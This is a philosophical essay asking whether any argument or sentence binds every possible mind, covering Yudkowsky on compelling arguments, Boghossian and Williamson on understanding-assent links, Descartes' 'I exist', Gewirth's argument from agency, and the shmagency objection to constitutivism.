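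The construction makes two assumptions. One is that the rest of the system uses the reversed signal. If the grey man only changed a light on the front panel, the system would display dissent but go on reasoning and acting as if A were true. To make it really reject A, he has to intervene early enough to affect everything that depends on accepting A.

The other is that the result still counts as a mind. One commenter imagines an uploaded copy of himself attached to a device that resets it whenever anybody asks whether the sky is blue. He would call the upload a mind and the device something outside it. That seems to fit his case, and perhaps the grey man, but not the mind that stays at 1/4, which has nothing attached to it. It stays there because of its prior, and every Bayesian mind must have one. Simple logical steps are a harder case for this view because a system that rejects them may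 no longer understand the words, as defenders of the next view maintain.

### Mathematics, sane minds and survival

Some people conclude that morality is arbitrary because no moral argument would convince every mind, but the same reasoning would make arithmetic arbitrary, as well as geometry, the subject of the Tortoise's dispute. Yudkowsky accepts this. His opening example is "the sky is blue", which does not become a mere personal opinion because some possible mind would never believe it. He concludes that a belief's validity or objectivity can't depend on whether it would persuade every physically possible mind. If this view is true, it also applies to itself, so some possible minds would reject it.

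Another complaint is that the argument is aimed at a position nobody holds. A commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* asks who has ever denied that irrational minds are possible. He thinks the claim worth discussing is that some arguments would convince any sufficiently rational mind. Someone replied that most people do present their arguments as though everyone ought to be convinced. That may be true, but it does not answer the objection. Immanuel Kant, for example, thought that the basic principle of morality binds every rational being, but he did not expect it to convince the insane.

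A better answer is to ask what "rational" means. If a rational mind is by definition one that accepts the arguments in question, then the claim that all rational minds would accept them is true only by definition. Yudkowsky anticipated this move in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, which mentions people who say that anything which doesn't think their way is by definition not a mind. But "rational" could also mean something independent, such as a tendency to form true beliefs from many kinds of evidence. The claim then has real content, and it is probably correct for much of mathematics and physics. Yudkowsky can agree, since he allows that some arguments might convince every human with an intact brain. Such arguments still work only on minds that have the right dynamics, and anyone who wants to show that they work on a wider range of minds has to say which dynamics a thinker can't do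 without.

The need to survive might rule out some patterns of inference. Suppose a skater wants to stay alive, believes that the ice is too thin to hold her, and concludes that she should go out to the middle. If she acts on that conclusion, she will probably die. Among minds that function, meaning roughly that they get what they want more often because they want it, some patterns of inference may be universal. The mind that stays at 1/4 would pay up to 75p for a ticket worth £1 if the next ball is white. If the barrel is actually 80 per cent red, the ticket is worth 20p on average, so a mind that pays 75p loses an average of 55p each time. Another commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* suggests that minds which have to look after themselves and compete for resources might differ from one another less than humans do.

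This is the best of the three objections, and it probably does show that lasting minds will mostly share some general habits, such as using modus ponens and learning from repeated experience. But the ice only removes the skater, which changes which minds exist without making any of them accept an argument. The pressure is also uneven. A mind could reject a single theorem about triangles for its whole life with almost no harm to itself, and an employee whose job depends on not seeing a certain point may do better by not seeing it. And functioning, as defined here, means getting what one wants, so a skater who wanted to drown would be functioning well as she headed for the middle. Survival does favour some wants over others, but whether intelligence as such does is a separate question, and according to the orthogonality thesis it does not.

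### Moral truth

Yudkowsky wrote these essays against two hopes about artificial intelligence. One was that some moral principle is so compelling that any AI would arrive at it without being programmed to. The other, milder hope, which he once held himself, was that an AI free of its makers' constraints would find its own way to virtue. When a commenter suggested giving an AI extensive information about human moral opinions and letting it work out who was right, Yudkowsky asked what code it would use to judge and where that code had come from. The commenter replied that the code would ultimately trace back to a programmer, but by a route no human could follow. The commenter may well be right, but the AI's verdict would still depend on the original program, and a different program given the same opinions could reach a different one.

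Moral truths could still exist even if no sentence compels every mind. A mind that never accepts that cruelty is wrong does not make cruelty all right, just as a mind that never accepts that the sky is blue does not change the sky's colour. But the argument does rule out defining moral truth as whatever every possible mind would come to accept, because there is nothing that every possible mind would accept.

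The view is also compatible with most of Kant's position. Kant held that rejecting the moral law is irrational, which is a claim about what reason requires. The grey man example shows that an agent can refuse, but not whether refusing is a mistake. The Tortoise was mistaken to refuse because it had already committed itself by accepting A and B. To show that an agent who rejects morality is mistaken in the same way, a Kantian needs to find something the agent is already committed to.

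Yudkowsky's account has the same gap. A commenter on *Created Already In Motion* objects that even if a mind has to start somewhere, it may have started in the wrong place. A mind can examine its starting point only with the dynamics it already has, so the mind that stays at 1/4 would find nothing wrong with its prior.

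## The view that some sentences bind whoever understands them

As the grey man showed, someone could build a system that does not accept a given argument, whatever the argument is. A philosopher who thinks that certain sentences bind every thinker can agree, and reply that some of those systems do not understand the argument. If a machine rejects the sentence "if it is raining, it is raining", perhaps "if" does not mean *if* in that machine.

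Put exactly, the view is that for at least one sentence s:

Necessarily, whoever understands s assents to s.

Philosophers say there is an understanding-assent link for a sentence s if, necessarily, whoever understands s assents to it. Assent here means belief rather than speech, since a competent speaker may find it embarrassing to assert something trivial, as Åsa Wikforss notes in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?* (2010). "Necessarily" excludes links that hold only because of how human brains happen to work. One good example would establish the view, so an opponent has to show that every candidate fails.

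A link would not take away anyone's ability to refuse. Necessarily, every bachelor is unmarried, but a bachelor can still marry, and then he is no longer a bachelor. Similarly, a thinker could stop assenting to a linked sentence, but she would then no longer understand it. The link is an entailment from understanding the sentence to assenting to it, so it holds trivially for a rock, which understands nothing.

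People's reactions to odd remarks give the idea some support. Wikforss recounts an example that Paul Grice and Peter Strawson published in 1956. If a man says that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, we don't believe him, but a good enough performance from the child would change our minds. If he says that the three-year-old is an adult, and isn't joking or speaking figuratively, we conclude that he doesn't know what one of his words means.

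### Boghossian on "if" and "and"

Paul Boghossian reached the links through a question about justification. In his half of Boghossian and Williamson's *Blind Reasoning* (2003), he imagines wanting to know what is on at Carnegie Hall. He learns from the schedule that if today is the 20th, Martha Argerich is playing, and from his calendar that today is the 20th. He concludes that she is playing today and picks up the phone.

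The inference is valid, but validity is not enough to justify that conclusion. From the premise that x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and n is greater than 2, it follows that xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. Someone who jumped to this conclusion without knowing of any proof of Fermat's last theorem would not be justified. Boghossian's justification also can't depend on his knowing that modus ponens is valid, because he would need modus ponens to apply that knowledge to the concert, and Carroll's regress would begin.

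He answers that a thinker may make certain inferences "blind", with nothing to support them, and still be blameless. Suppose nobody can have a thought containing *if* without treating p and "if p, then q" as a reason to believe q. Then nobody could have checked the inference before being willing to make it, and it seems unfair to blame anyone for not checking first.

The supposition about "if" would supply the link. It is plausible because it is hard to see what else knowing the word could be. Someone who uses "if" in all the usual places but never draws a conclusion from it appears to be just making a noise. "And" is a simpler case. On this account, anyone who has the concept is ready to infer "Mary ate the apple" from "Mary ate the apple and the pear", a step logicians call conjunction elimination. On the same account, Kripke's pupil, who believes that all ravens are black but can't apply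 this to a particular raven, would not understand "all".

Boghossian saw that this proves too much unless he restricts it. Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules: from A, infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B", infer B. Together they let one infer any sentence from any other. Boghossian replies that nobody can follow these rules, since a state that leads to every conclusion is not recognizable as belief. He cannot make the same reply about "boche", an old insult for Germans, because bigots do think thoughts that use this concept. According to Michael Dummett, having the concept means being willing to infer from someone's being German that he is boche, and from his being boche that he is cruel.

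Boghossian (2003), in *Epistemic Analyticity*, calls concepts like "Boche" defective because safer versions are available. A physicist, for example, can have the concept of a neutrino by accepting only that if anything fits neutrino theory, neutrinos do, which leaves open whether anything does. He argues that "if" has no safer version, because stating one would require "if". He therefore counts "if" as a sound concept and the inferences built into it as legitimate. "Boche" may be a poor example, because historians of the First World War understand the word without being willing to infer that anybody is cruel. This suggests that a person can understand a word without using it to reason.

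### Peter, Stephen and McGee

Timothy Williamson, the main opponent of understanding-assent links, tested them on a very plain sentence, "Every vixen is a vixen". In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he describes two native English speakers who understand this sentence but do not assent to it.

Peter holds that "every F is a G" entails that there is at least one F. His reading has a long history, but most modern logicians disagree with it and count "every unicorn is white" as true because no unicorn is an exception. Peter also believes that foxes do not exist, because of a conspiracy theory he found online. He therefore rejects "every vixen is a vixen", since he thinks it entails that there is at least one vixen and he believes there are none.

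Stephen, whose beliefs about foxes are ordinary, works on vagueness and holds that a sentence applying a vague word to a borderline case is neither true nor false. "Vixen" presumably has borderline cases among the animals from which foxes gradually evolved. Let b be one of them. On Stephen's logic, neither "b is a vixen" nor "if b is a vixen, b is a vixen" has a truth value. Since a generalization is true only if all its instances are, he does not assent to "Every vixen is a vixen". He does not call it false either, because none of its instances is false.

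Vann McGee, unlike these two, is a real logician, and in 1985 he published purported counterexamples to modus ponens. *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011), a handout from a philosophy course at Notre Dame, reproduces Williamson's account of one of them. Before the 1980 American election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with John Anderson, another Republican, a distant third. People who had read the polls had good reason to believe both of these:

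- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
- A Republican will win.

Before the 1980 US presidential election, people who had seen the polls had good reason to believe two premises. The first was that if a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. The second was that a Republican will win. By modus ponens, if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. But they had no reason to believe that, because Carter, the Democrat, was much more likely than Anderson to beat Reagan. Suppose the chances were 90 per cent for Reagan, 9 for Carter and 1 for Anderson. The first premise is then certain and the second has a probability of 91 per cent. Yet Anderson wins in only a tenth of the cases in which Reagan loses, so the conclusion seems to deserve a confidence of 10 per cent.

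Most logicians still think modus ponens is valid. One defence is to read "if A then B" as "not A, or B". The conclusion then becomes "Reagan or Anderson will win", which is 91 per cent likely. Williamson assumes for the sake of argument that the majority is right. He needs McGee to understand "if", and it would be strange to deny this of a specialist who publishes on conditionals in the best journals.

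A defender of the links can respond by weakening them. McGee's examples put one conditional inside another, and he would presumably draw the same conclusion as anyone else in the simple case about Martha Argerich. For "and", Boghossian requires only that a person be ready to accept at least some instances of the inference. If he requires no more for "if", McGee does not refute him, and Williamson has to rely on an imaginary logician who rejects the simple cases as well.

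### Why Williamson counts them as competent

Peter and Stephen speak English as well as their neighbours do, and they firmly intend "every" in its ordinary sense. Their theory about the word may be false, but a false theory of a word's meaning is not enough to change what one means by it. A visit to a zoo might lead Peter to accept "Every vixen is a vixen" without teaching him anything about English.

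Williamson supports this verdict with two older ideas, and Rattan and Wikforss quote him on both in *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?*. The first, from W. V. Quine, is that the standing of a belief depends on its place among the believer's other beliefs, so orthodoxy on many points can make up for unorthodoxy on one. The second, from Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, is that what a person's words mean depends partly on the community around him. Burge's example is a man who says he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, but the man still has a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about some ailment he has invented.

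Burge thinks that this man understands "arthritis" incompletely, so one could try to save the links by restricting them to people who understand a word fully. Williamson objects that McGee is the sort of expert others defer to. Rattan and Wikforss answer that even experts can understand their concepts incompletely, and that deep disagreement among them is a sign of this. They concede that Williamson's examples are "devastating" against a link that covers everyone who understands a word at all. The examples don't refute their restricted link, but it is hard to say whom that link covers. If McGee does not fully understand "if", possibly nobody does, and the restricted link would then bind no actual thinker.

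Williamson also thinks that a language with such links would work badly. An innovator may have good reasons to doubt what now looks like a conceptual truth, and if those doubts counted as incompetence in the language, its speakers could not benefit from them. This argument is weaker, because even if the links exist, a reformer can argue in ordinary English that people would be better off with a different conditional, and they can adopt one. This would change the meaning of "if", but she need not mind. A logician who thinks that the English "if" has never obeyed modus ponens is a harder case. But she probably still uses modus ponens when she reads concert listings, and a defender of the links can treat her everyday reasoning as better evidence of what she means than her theory.

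### Boghossian's underived dispositions

Boghossian (2020), in *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, makes that defence precise by adopting a condition from Christopher Peacocke. To have the concept *and*, a thinker must find conjunction elimination "primitively compelling", which means compelling when considered by itself and not inferred from anything else. A logician can still find an inference compelling in this way after rejecting it on theoretical grounds, just as a stick half under water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Understanding then requires an underived disposition to assent, so the logician's refusal to assent does not refute the link between the two.

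Williamson replies that the expert can lose the disposition to make the inference, since dispositions can be habits and people lose habits. Boghossian (2020), in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, calls this expert Vanna. At first she can see why people infer that Mary ate the apple, but she explains that the inference fails in some remote field such as quantum mechanics. Later she isn't tempted by it and can't see why anyone would accept it, apart from indoctrination. Boghossian doubts that she still means *and* by then, and he thinks her expertise doesn't guarantee that she does. Albert Einstein was an expert too, but in his theory "simultaneous" no longer expresses the two-place relation that it used to.

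Boghossian adds that if Vanna's sophisticated reasons play no part in persuading us that she understands "and", someone should be able to describe a child who masters the word without ever recognizing that Mary ate the apple. He is confident that nobody can. Williamson replies that Vanna is nothing like the child, because she remembers what it was like to assent and can predict what other people will infer and argue with them about it. In *Boghossian on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori Once Again* (2020), a later chapter of their joint book, he compares her to a mathematics student who gradually stops being tempted by a certain kind of mistake.

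The child test is about learning a word, while a link has to cover everyone who understands the word, including those who learned it long ago. Many children learn to read by sounding out letters, and adults who no longer do this can still read. But Vanna's remaining abilities create a difficulty for Williamson. To predict what her neighbours will say, she has to get from "they believe that it is late and that the shops are shut" to "they believe that it is late". If she can do that, she still makes the inference somewhere in her reasoning, whatever she thinks of it. If she can't, it is doubtful that she can do everything Williamson says she can. Boghossian's argument seems stronger for the simplest steps.

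Boghossian's claim is weaker than the original link, though. On his account, Early Vanna has no defect in her understanding of "and", even though she feels tempted to make the inference and refuses, so understanding guarantees only the temptation. It is also unclear whether that guarantee extends beyond people. Smokrovic defends a similar view, that normal reasoners have spontaneous and possibly unconscious default dispositions to accept the simplest valid steps. That may well be true of normal human reasoners, but as the Notre Dame handout observes, facts about how human reasoning works look contingent, and a link has to hold necessarily.

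On a milder view, understanding a sentence gives a thinker a reason to assent but does not make her assent. *Williamson on Conceptual Truth* (2006), a post on a philosophy blog, complained that Williamson was attacking a claim no current philosopher of the subject defended, that everyone who understands a conceptual truth knows it. Boghossian holds the milder view about sentences such as "All quadrilaterals have four interior angles". The definition of a quadrilateral mentions four sides but no angles, so a person can understand the word before it occurs to her that quadrilaterals have four angles. Once it does, her understanding justifies her in accepting the sentence. An expert who rejects the sentence has the same justification but can't see it. She is like a man who clearly sees a fox in New York but wrongly believes that all such animals there are a local breed of dog. Williamson answers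 that if no step towards the sentence seems cogent to her, the justification is out of her reach and not merely hidden. If Boghossian is right, the sentence binds her in the sense that she is rationally required to accept it, but she can fail to do so indefinitely.

### Wikforss's body of sentences

Paolo Casalegno described another speaker, Mary, who has a disability that prevents her from making any inferences. Shown a red box and a blue book, she correctly says, "The box is red and the book is blue." Casalegno thinks that she knows what "and" means. Boghossian doubts that she has fully mastered the word, but he replies that she has at least one competence with it, so understanding it may still require being able to either infer or describe things with it. He is willing to accept that different people come to a concept by different routes. This concession means that understanding a word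 is no longer tied to accepting any particular sentence or inference.

Wikforss agrees with Williamson that a competent speaker could doubt any one sentence, but she thinks that nobody could doubt them all and remain competent. She uses Burge's example of a man who says that he drinks orangutans for breakfast. He might really mean orangutans if he works at a zoo, or if a quack has sold him a cure that supposedly contains orangutan juice. If he has no such story, and his other remarks about orangutans fit a citrus fruit, he means orange juice.

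Wikforss also notices that Williamson always gives his deviant speakers a backstory, such as Peter's conspiracy theory or Stephen's work on vagueness. If agreement with other speakers were irrelevant to understanding, he could leave these stories out. Williamson says he could. He thinks background agreement is a practical requirement for useful conversation, but that understanding a word requires only enough involvement in the community's use of it. But without a story, it is hard to believe that someone knows the word "vixen" if they reject "Every vixen is a female fox" and everything connected with it. Involvement with a community also does not settle when a deviant use changes a word's meaning. Wikforss's proposal handles both kinds of case better than its rivals, although she does not say how much agreement is enough.

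Even if everyone who understands "vixen" must assent to at least one of the sentences S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ, it doesn't follow that everyone must assent to the single sentence "S₁ or S₂ or … or Sₙ". Williamson pointed out, in reply to an earlier suggestion of Boghossian's, that accepting one of several sentences is different from accepting their disjunction. Getting from one to the other takes an inference, which Mary cannot make and the Tortoise might decline to make. The disjunction might also be too long for anyone to read.

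### "I exist" and "I am now thinking"

René Descartes offers a different kind of candidate. In the *Meditations* (1641), he imagines a powerful demon is deceiving him about everything, and finds a belief the demon could not make false. Nobody can deceive a person who does not exist, so "I exist" is true whenever he says or thinks it.

Jaakko Hintikka argued in 1962 that this is not an ordinary inference from "I think". Hamlet thinks, but it does not follow that he existed. Standard logic allows the step from "a thinks" to "a exists" only because it assumes that every name refers to something. Hintikka looked instead at the act of saying or thinking the sentence. "De Gaulle does not exist" is consistent, and it was true in 1800. But de Gaulle could never have said it truly, because he had to exist to say it. "I do not exist" is self-defeating in the same way for anyone who says it.

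Burge extended the point in 1988. Thinking "I am now thinking" is enough to make it true. The same holds for "I am thinking, with this very thought, that writing requires concentration", because one can't think it without thinking that writing requires concentration. The whole thought is true even if writing doesn't require concentration.

These sentences verify themselves, meaning that anyone who thinks one of them of herself necessarily thinks something true. This is weaker than an understanding-assent link, because a person can think a thought without believing it. Descartes, for example, has to consider whether he exists before he concludes that he does. Similarly, "Someone understands at least one sentence" is true whenever anybody understands it, but a philosopher who doubts that words have meanings will still deny it. Even the guarantee of truth depends on who is thinking. A reader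 can understand "I exist" in a dead person's diary, although it is no longer true of the person who wrote it.

Some people have denied their own existence. Patients with Cotard's syndrome, a rare psychiatric condition, sometimes insist that they are dead or do not exist. In 1979 the philosopher Peter Unger published an essay called "I Do Not Exist". He argued, roughly, that removing a single cell never turns a person into no person, so if he had ever existed, he would still exist after his last cell was removed. Since that is absurd, he concluded that he had never existed. If Descartes is right, this conclusion was false whenever Unger thought it, but he surely understood it. Boghossian could reply that Unger still found "I exist" primitively compelling, which is probably true, but Unger argued against it anyway.

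Thinking "I exist" also does little to make it true, since Descartes would still have existed if he had been thinking about something else. In Burge's examples, thinking the thought does make it true, but only the fact that the thought is occurring is established this way. A thinker cannot work out from any of these sentences what kind of thing it is or what it should want.

### What a sentence would need to bind everyone who understands it

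A sentence could bind every system that understands it only if understanding depended on that sentence in particular. Boghossian thinks simple instances of conjunction elimination and modus ponens come close, though he makes some allowance for different routes to the same concept. Wikforss thinks no single sentence qualifies, but a large enough body of them does. Williamson rejects both claims.

For a sentence to bind any system that understands it, the system would have to assent to it whatever else it believes. Boghossian, Wikforss and Williamson agree that it might not. Boghossian's link between understanding and assent guarantees only an inclination to assent, which a theory can override. Wikforss holds that someone with a good enough background story can reject any one sentence and still understand it. Williamson makes the same point with his invented characters Peter and Stephen.

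The connection would also have to hold for thinkers with any psychology. Boghossian would say that his does, because it follows from what it is to have the concept. Smokrovic's default dispositions belong to normal reasoners and may not extend to other thinkers. Wikforss would apply her looser requirement to anyone whose words others can interpret. Williamson would require only that speakers of a public language participate enough in its use.

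If the aim is to bind a thinker to the truth, the sentence must also be true. "I exist" and "I am now thinking" best meet this condition, as Descartes, Hintikka and Burge would agree. Boghossian relies on the concept not being defective. Wikforss observes that understanding a sentence could be linked to accepting it even if it is false, and cites Matti Eklund's suggestion that understanding "true" requires a disposition to accept certain untrue principles. The unrestricted truth schema behind Curry's paradox may be one of them.

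Finally, the thinker would have to lose something by refusing the sentence. If late Vanna has lost the concept *and* but has a close substitute, she can go on talking, making plans and buying pears. Williamson would deny that she loses the concept by dissenting, and Wikforss would say that she loses it only when the dissent spreads widely enough. Boghossian's best answer concerns "if", since anyone who gave up "if" altogether could no longer consider a theory without accepting it. But his argument shows at most that a thinker needs some conditional or other. A conditional that obeyed modus ponens only in simple cases would still have let him work out who was playing at Carnegie Hall.

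## The view that some sentences bind whoever acts

The University of Chicago philosopher Alan Gewirth (1912–2004) thought that everyone who acts is already committed to certain premises, and that a moral principle follows from them. If he was right, a person who rejects the principle contradicts her own commitments whenever she acts on purpose, whatever she wants. Christine Korsgaard and J. David Velleman instead derive norms from the nature of action.

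### From a purpose to a right

Gewirth published the argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Each step is a judgement an agent makes about herself. The first five steps below follow *Gewirth's Argument* (2021), a Pomona College class handout, and the sixth follows the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*.

1. I am doing X in order to achieve E.
2. My purpose, E, is good.
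3. Freedom and well-being are goods I can't do without, whatever my purpose is.
4. I must therefore have them.
5. I have a right to them, so other people ought at least not to interfere with them.
6. All agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

For Gewirth, an action is something a person chooses to do for a purpose, so a sneeze doesn't count. "Good" in step 2 means only that the agent thinks the purpose is worth achieving by some standard of her own. A burglar thinks getting into the house is worthwhile, even if he also thinks burglary is wrong.

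Step 3 concerns what any purpose requires. A mountaineer needs rope and a tomato grower doesn't, but both need to be alive and in control of what they do. Freedom is controlling one's behaviour by one's own unforced choice, which violence, deception or addiction can take away. Well-being starts with life, health and food. It also includes keeping one's ability to act, for example by not being robbed, and increasing it, for example through education.

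The right in step 5 is "prudential", because the agent claims it for her own sake. It becomes moral in step 6. Her only ground for claiming it was that she is an agent with purposes, and so are other people. Gewirth concludes that everyone should respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own. He calls this the Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC). It also requires helping people who can't secure these goods themselves, if the helper doesn't have to give up something comparable.

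Donald Regan argues that an agent need only value a much narrower freedom than Gewirth supposes. Someone who only wants to finish a jigsaw needs to be free to move the pieces, but does not need to be free to travel. Gewirth's argument depends on the broader freedom because otherwise agents would claim different goods, and no single set of rights would follow. Gewirth could reply that the person will eventually finish the jigsaw and then want something else. That is a good reply for people, who expect their purposes to change, but it would not work for an agent with one permanent purpose.

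### Dialectical necessity

Even if every step is sound, the argument proves only that each agent must hold that agents have rights, not that they do have them. Gewirth calls such a claim "dialectically necessary", meaning that an agent can't consistently deny it from her own standpoint as an agent. Someone who sells a painting as a Vermeer is similarly committed to its being a Vermeer, even if someone else painted it. The seller could have avoided her commitment by not selling the painting, but an agent can avoid hers only by never acting.

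Gewirth starts from the judgements a woman has to make when she acts, and infers that she must claim rights. He hopes to escape David Hume's rule that no "ought" follows from an "is", because he doesn't infer that she has rights from the fact that she acts.

Deryck Beyleveld, the argument's most persistent defender, gives a more exact definition in *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding*. On his account, if an agent, whom he calls Agnes, denies that she ought to comply with a dialectically necessary principle, she misunderstands what it is for her to be anagent and so implies that she isn't one. But she has to presuppose that she is an agent to make any claim about what she may or ought to do. Her position resembles that of someone who says "I do not exist", except that finding the conflict takes a long argument.

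Gewirth's argument is made in the first person. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights and Moral Duties* similarly addresses its argument only to "you" as you read it. It asks readers not to reject a claim merely because they foresee trouble if they accept it. But it is often reasonable to reject a premise because of what follows from it. Gewirth's argument is supposed to remove that option, because an agent who gives up "my purpose is good" will accept it again the next time she acts.

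### From "I must have these" to "I have a right to these"

Most of the dispute is about step 5, for which the Pomona handout gives a proof by contradiction. Suppose I deny that other people ought to refrain from interfering with my freedom and well-being. Then they may interfere, so it is permissible for me not to have these things. But I already said in step 4 that I must have them.

But "must" and "permissible" may not be about the same thing. A goalkeeper must stop the ball, but she doesn't think the striker ought to refrain from shooting. A question on another Pomona College page is whether someone who needs a heart transplant to live is logically committed to thinking he has a right to one. Suppose there is one heart and two patients. Each can think he must have it and still accept, without contradicting himself, that the surgeon may give it to the other.

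Gewirth answered that an agent who says "I must have freedom and well-being" is prescribing something, not making a detached remark about means and ends, as a doctor might about a patient. If she adds that other people may take these away, she seems to withdraw the prescription. This answer helps only if the prescription is addressed to other people. If it is addressed only to the agent, she can follow it by holding on to her freedom while admitting that others break no rule by trying to stop her. If it is already addressed to others, step 4 contains the right that step 5 was meant to establish, and step 4 no longer follows from step 3.

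The proof also assumes that whoever denies "they ought to refrain" must accept "they may interfere". The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre compared belief in human rights to belief in witches and unicorns. Someone who doesn't believe in witches can deny that her neighbour is a wicked witch without implying that the neighbour is a good one. Similarly, an agent who thinks all talk of what people may and ought to do is superstition can deny that others ought to refrain without giving them permission to interfere. Beyleveld rules this agent out from the start, because he presupposes that anyone capable of reason and understanding has to face the question of what, if anything, she may or ought to do. That is plausible for people, who constantly have to justify themselves to one another, but a system could pursue goals very effectively without ever considering that question.

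Beyleveld thinks critics have misread the argument. E. J. Bond, Bernard Williams and Korsgaard all took Gewirth to be reasoning from what Agnes needs. They objected that Agnes may need her own freedom for all her purposes, but she doesn't need another agent, Brian, to have his. Beyleveld replies that the argument does not rest on her need. It rests on the fact that she can't rationally reject a certain principle about means: if she needs something for a purpose, she ought to secure it or give up the purpose. Since some things are needed for action in general, Agnes ought to defend her possession of them unless she is willing to accept the damage to her ability to act. (Because of this "unless", the PGC lets people harm themselves in ways that Immanuel Kant's principle forbids, as Beyleveld's *Gewirth versus Kant on Kant’s Maxim of Reason* (2016) points out.)

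To extend the argument to Brian, Beyleveld needs such commitments to be universal in a strong sense. We can write N(Agnes, p) for "it is dialectically necessary for Agnes to accept p", and assume N(Agnes, Agnes ought to do X).

- **Distributive universality:** N(Brian, Brian ought to do X).
- **Collective universality:** N(Agnes, Brian ought to do X).

The distributive version is uncontroversial, since Brian is an agent too. Beyleveld acknowledges that the collective version is "highly contested". Gewirth's own argument for it assumes that Agnes must claim her rights simply as an agent. If she says instead that she has them because she is clever, she has to admit that she would have none if she were stupid. That contradicts what she must claim whether she is clever or not. She therefore has to accept that being an agent is enough to have rights, for Brian as well as for her.

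That is a good argument against an agent who already claims rights and wants to reserve them for clever people, but it is less effective against one who has not yet claimed any. A prosecutor can accept that the defence lawyer ought to seek an acquittal without treating this as a standard for her own conduct. Similarly, Agnes can agree that Brian ought to defend his freedom and well-being, and then try to get past his defences. To reach the PGC, Beyleveld needs her to accept Brian's "ought" as a standard for her own conduct.

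His second argument tries to supply this. To do what she ought to do, Agnes needs Brian not to interfere, so she must hold that he ought not to interfere. But she can intelligibly demand this of him only if he can accept the demand without denying his own agency. The demand therefore can't require him to act against commitments he has as an agent, and she must respect those commitments too. The second half of the argument is persuasive, because there is something wrong with making a demand that the other person could not rationally accept. The first half relies on inferring "Brian ought not to interfere" from "I need Brian not to interfere", and the goalkeeper declines to make that inference. Beyleveld has a serious argument that Agnes must recognize other people's claims if she makes claims on them, but he has not shown that she must make any.

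David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller have checked the argument by computer. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) describes how they encoded it in a formal logic, and *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) reports that automated theorem provers found some minor problems and helped to fix them. This is good evidence that the conclusion follows from the premises as encoded. It can't show whether an agent must accept those premises, and someone who doubts that needs imply rights will reject any premise that connects the two.

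### Norms from what action is

Korsgaard and Velleman are the best-known defenders of constitutivism, the view that some norms bind agents because of what action is. Korsgaard holds that to act is to constitute oneself, roughly, to make oneself a single agent instead of a collection of impulses. Velleman holds that action aims at intelligibility, or doing what makes sense to oneself. A man who walks into the kitchen and forgets why he came will usually stop, because nothing he might do next makes sense to him.

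Chess shows how an aim can produce a norm. Playing chess requires trying to checkmate your opponent, and for anyone trying to do that, the correct move is the one most likely to succeed. As Silverstein (2015) explains in *The Shmagency Question*, constitutivists hope that the aim of action will end a regress of questions. If someone asks why she should follow a norm, we can usually answer only by citing another norm, which she can question in the same way. But if acting at all means being subject to a certain norm, there seems to be no room to ask whether one should follow it.

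People must still be able to break the norm. If every failure to meet it stopped a person from being an agent, every agent would meet it and nobody could be criticized for breaking it. Constitutivists therefore need an aim that an agent can pursue badly, as a poor chess player does when she tries to win but leaves her queen unprotected.

### Agents and shmagents

The chess comparison also suggests an objection, because the norms of chess matter to a player only if she has some reason to play. If the building is about to collapse, the players should leave, whatever the correct chess move is. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, argues that the norms of agency likewise matter only to someone who has a reason to be an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the aim that is supposed to define action. The shmagent is told that he can't count as an agent without aiming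 at self-constitution. He replies that we may classify him as we like and asks why he should be an agent. Constitutivists would have to give him a reason that doesn't come from the norms of agency, because he is asking why those norms should matter to him.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency, unlike chess, can't be questioned from outside. A chess player can step back from the game and consider whether to go on with it, but she does this as an agent. If she considers whether to go on being an agent, she is still weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Even someone contemplating suicide is trying to find out whether she has a good enough reason. Ferrero agrees that beings wholly indifferent to the standards of agency could exist. One of them might even produce the shmagent's speech, but this would be no more of a challenge than a parrot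 reciting it.

Enoch had anticipated something like this. He suggests that even if agency is inescapable, the shmagent can take part half-heartedly, under protest. Ferrero answers that a person can pretend to play chess without really playing, but anyone who pretends to act is acting, because pretending is something she does on purpose. He adds that if an agent discovered that she had no reason to be an agent, she would have to stop responding to reasons immediately, but stopping for that reason would be another response to a reason.

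Ferrero is right that nobody can argue for being a shmagent without acting. But he concedes that this only disarms the sceptic without refuting him. It's also unclear whether being unable to avoid something gives it any authority, since we don't conclude that a climber who has fallen ought to be falling just because she can't stop herself.

Silverstein also defends constitutivism, but he denies that agency is inescapable, since people escape it every night by falling asleep. He grants that an agent can leave agency intentionally only by acting, but he argues that this doesn't prevent escape. He compares it to leaving his office, which he can do even though he must first do something in it, such as moving his chair towards the door.

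He thinks that Enoch's question combines two questions. An agent can ask whether to remain one, as people do when they consider a nap or a general anaesthetic, or when a soldier wonders whether to throw himself on a grenade. This question can be settled by the norms of agency, which keep their authority even if they sometimes imply that the agent should stop being one. Paakkunainen's *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* (2018) similarly argues that agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent.

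The other question is whether someone who is not an agent has a reason to become one. Silverstein considers this question unintelligible because only beings that can act for reasons have reasons to act. A sleeper, for example, does not wake up for a reason. Enoch can say that shmagents have reasons for "shmaction", but one could also invent "raction" for rocks, and that would not make anyone worry about what rocks have reason to do.

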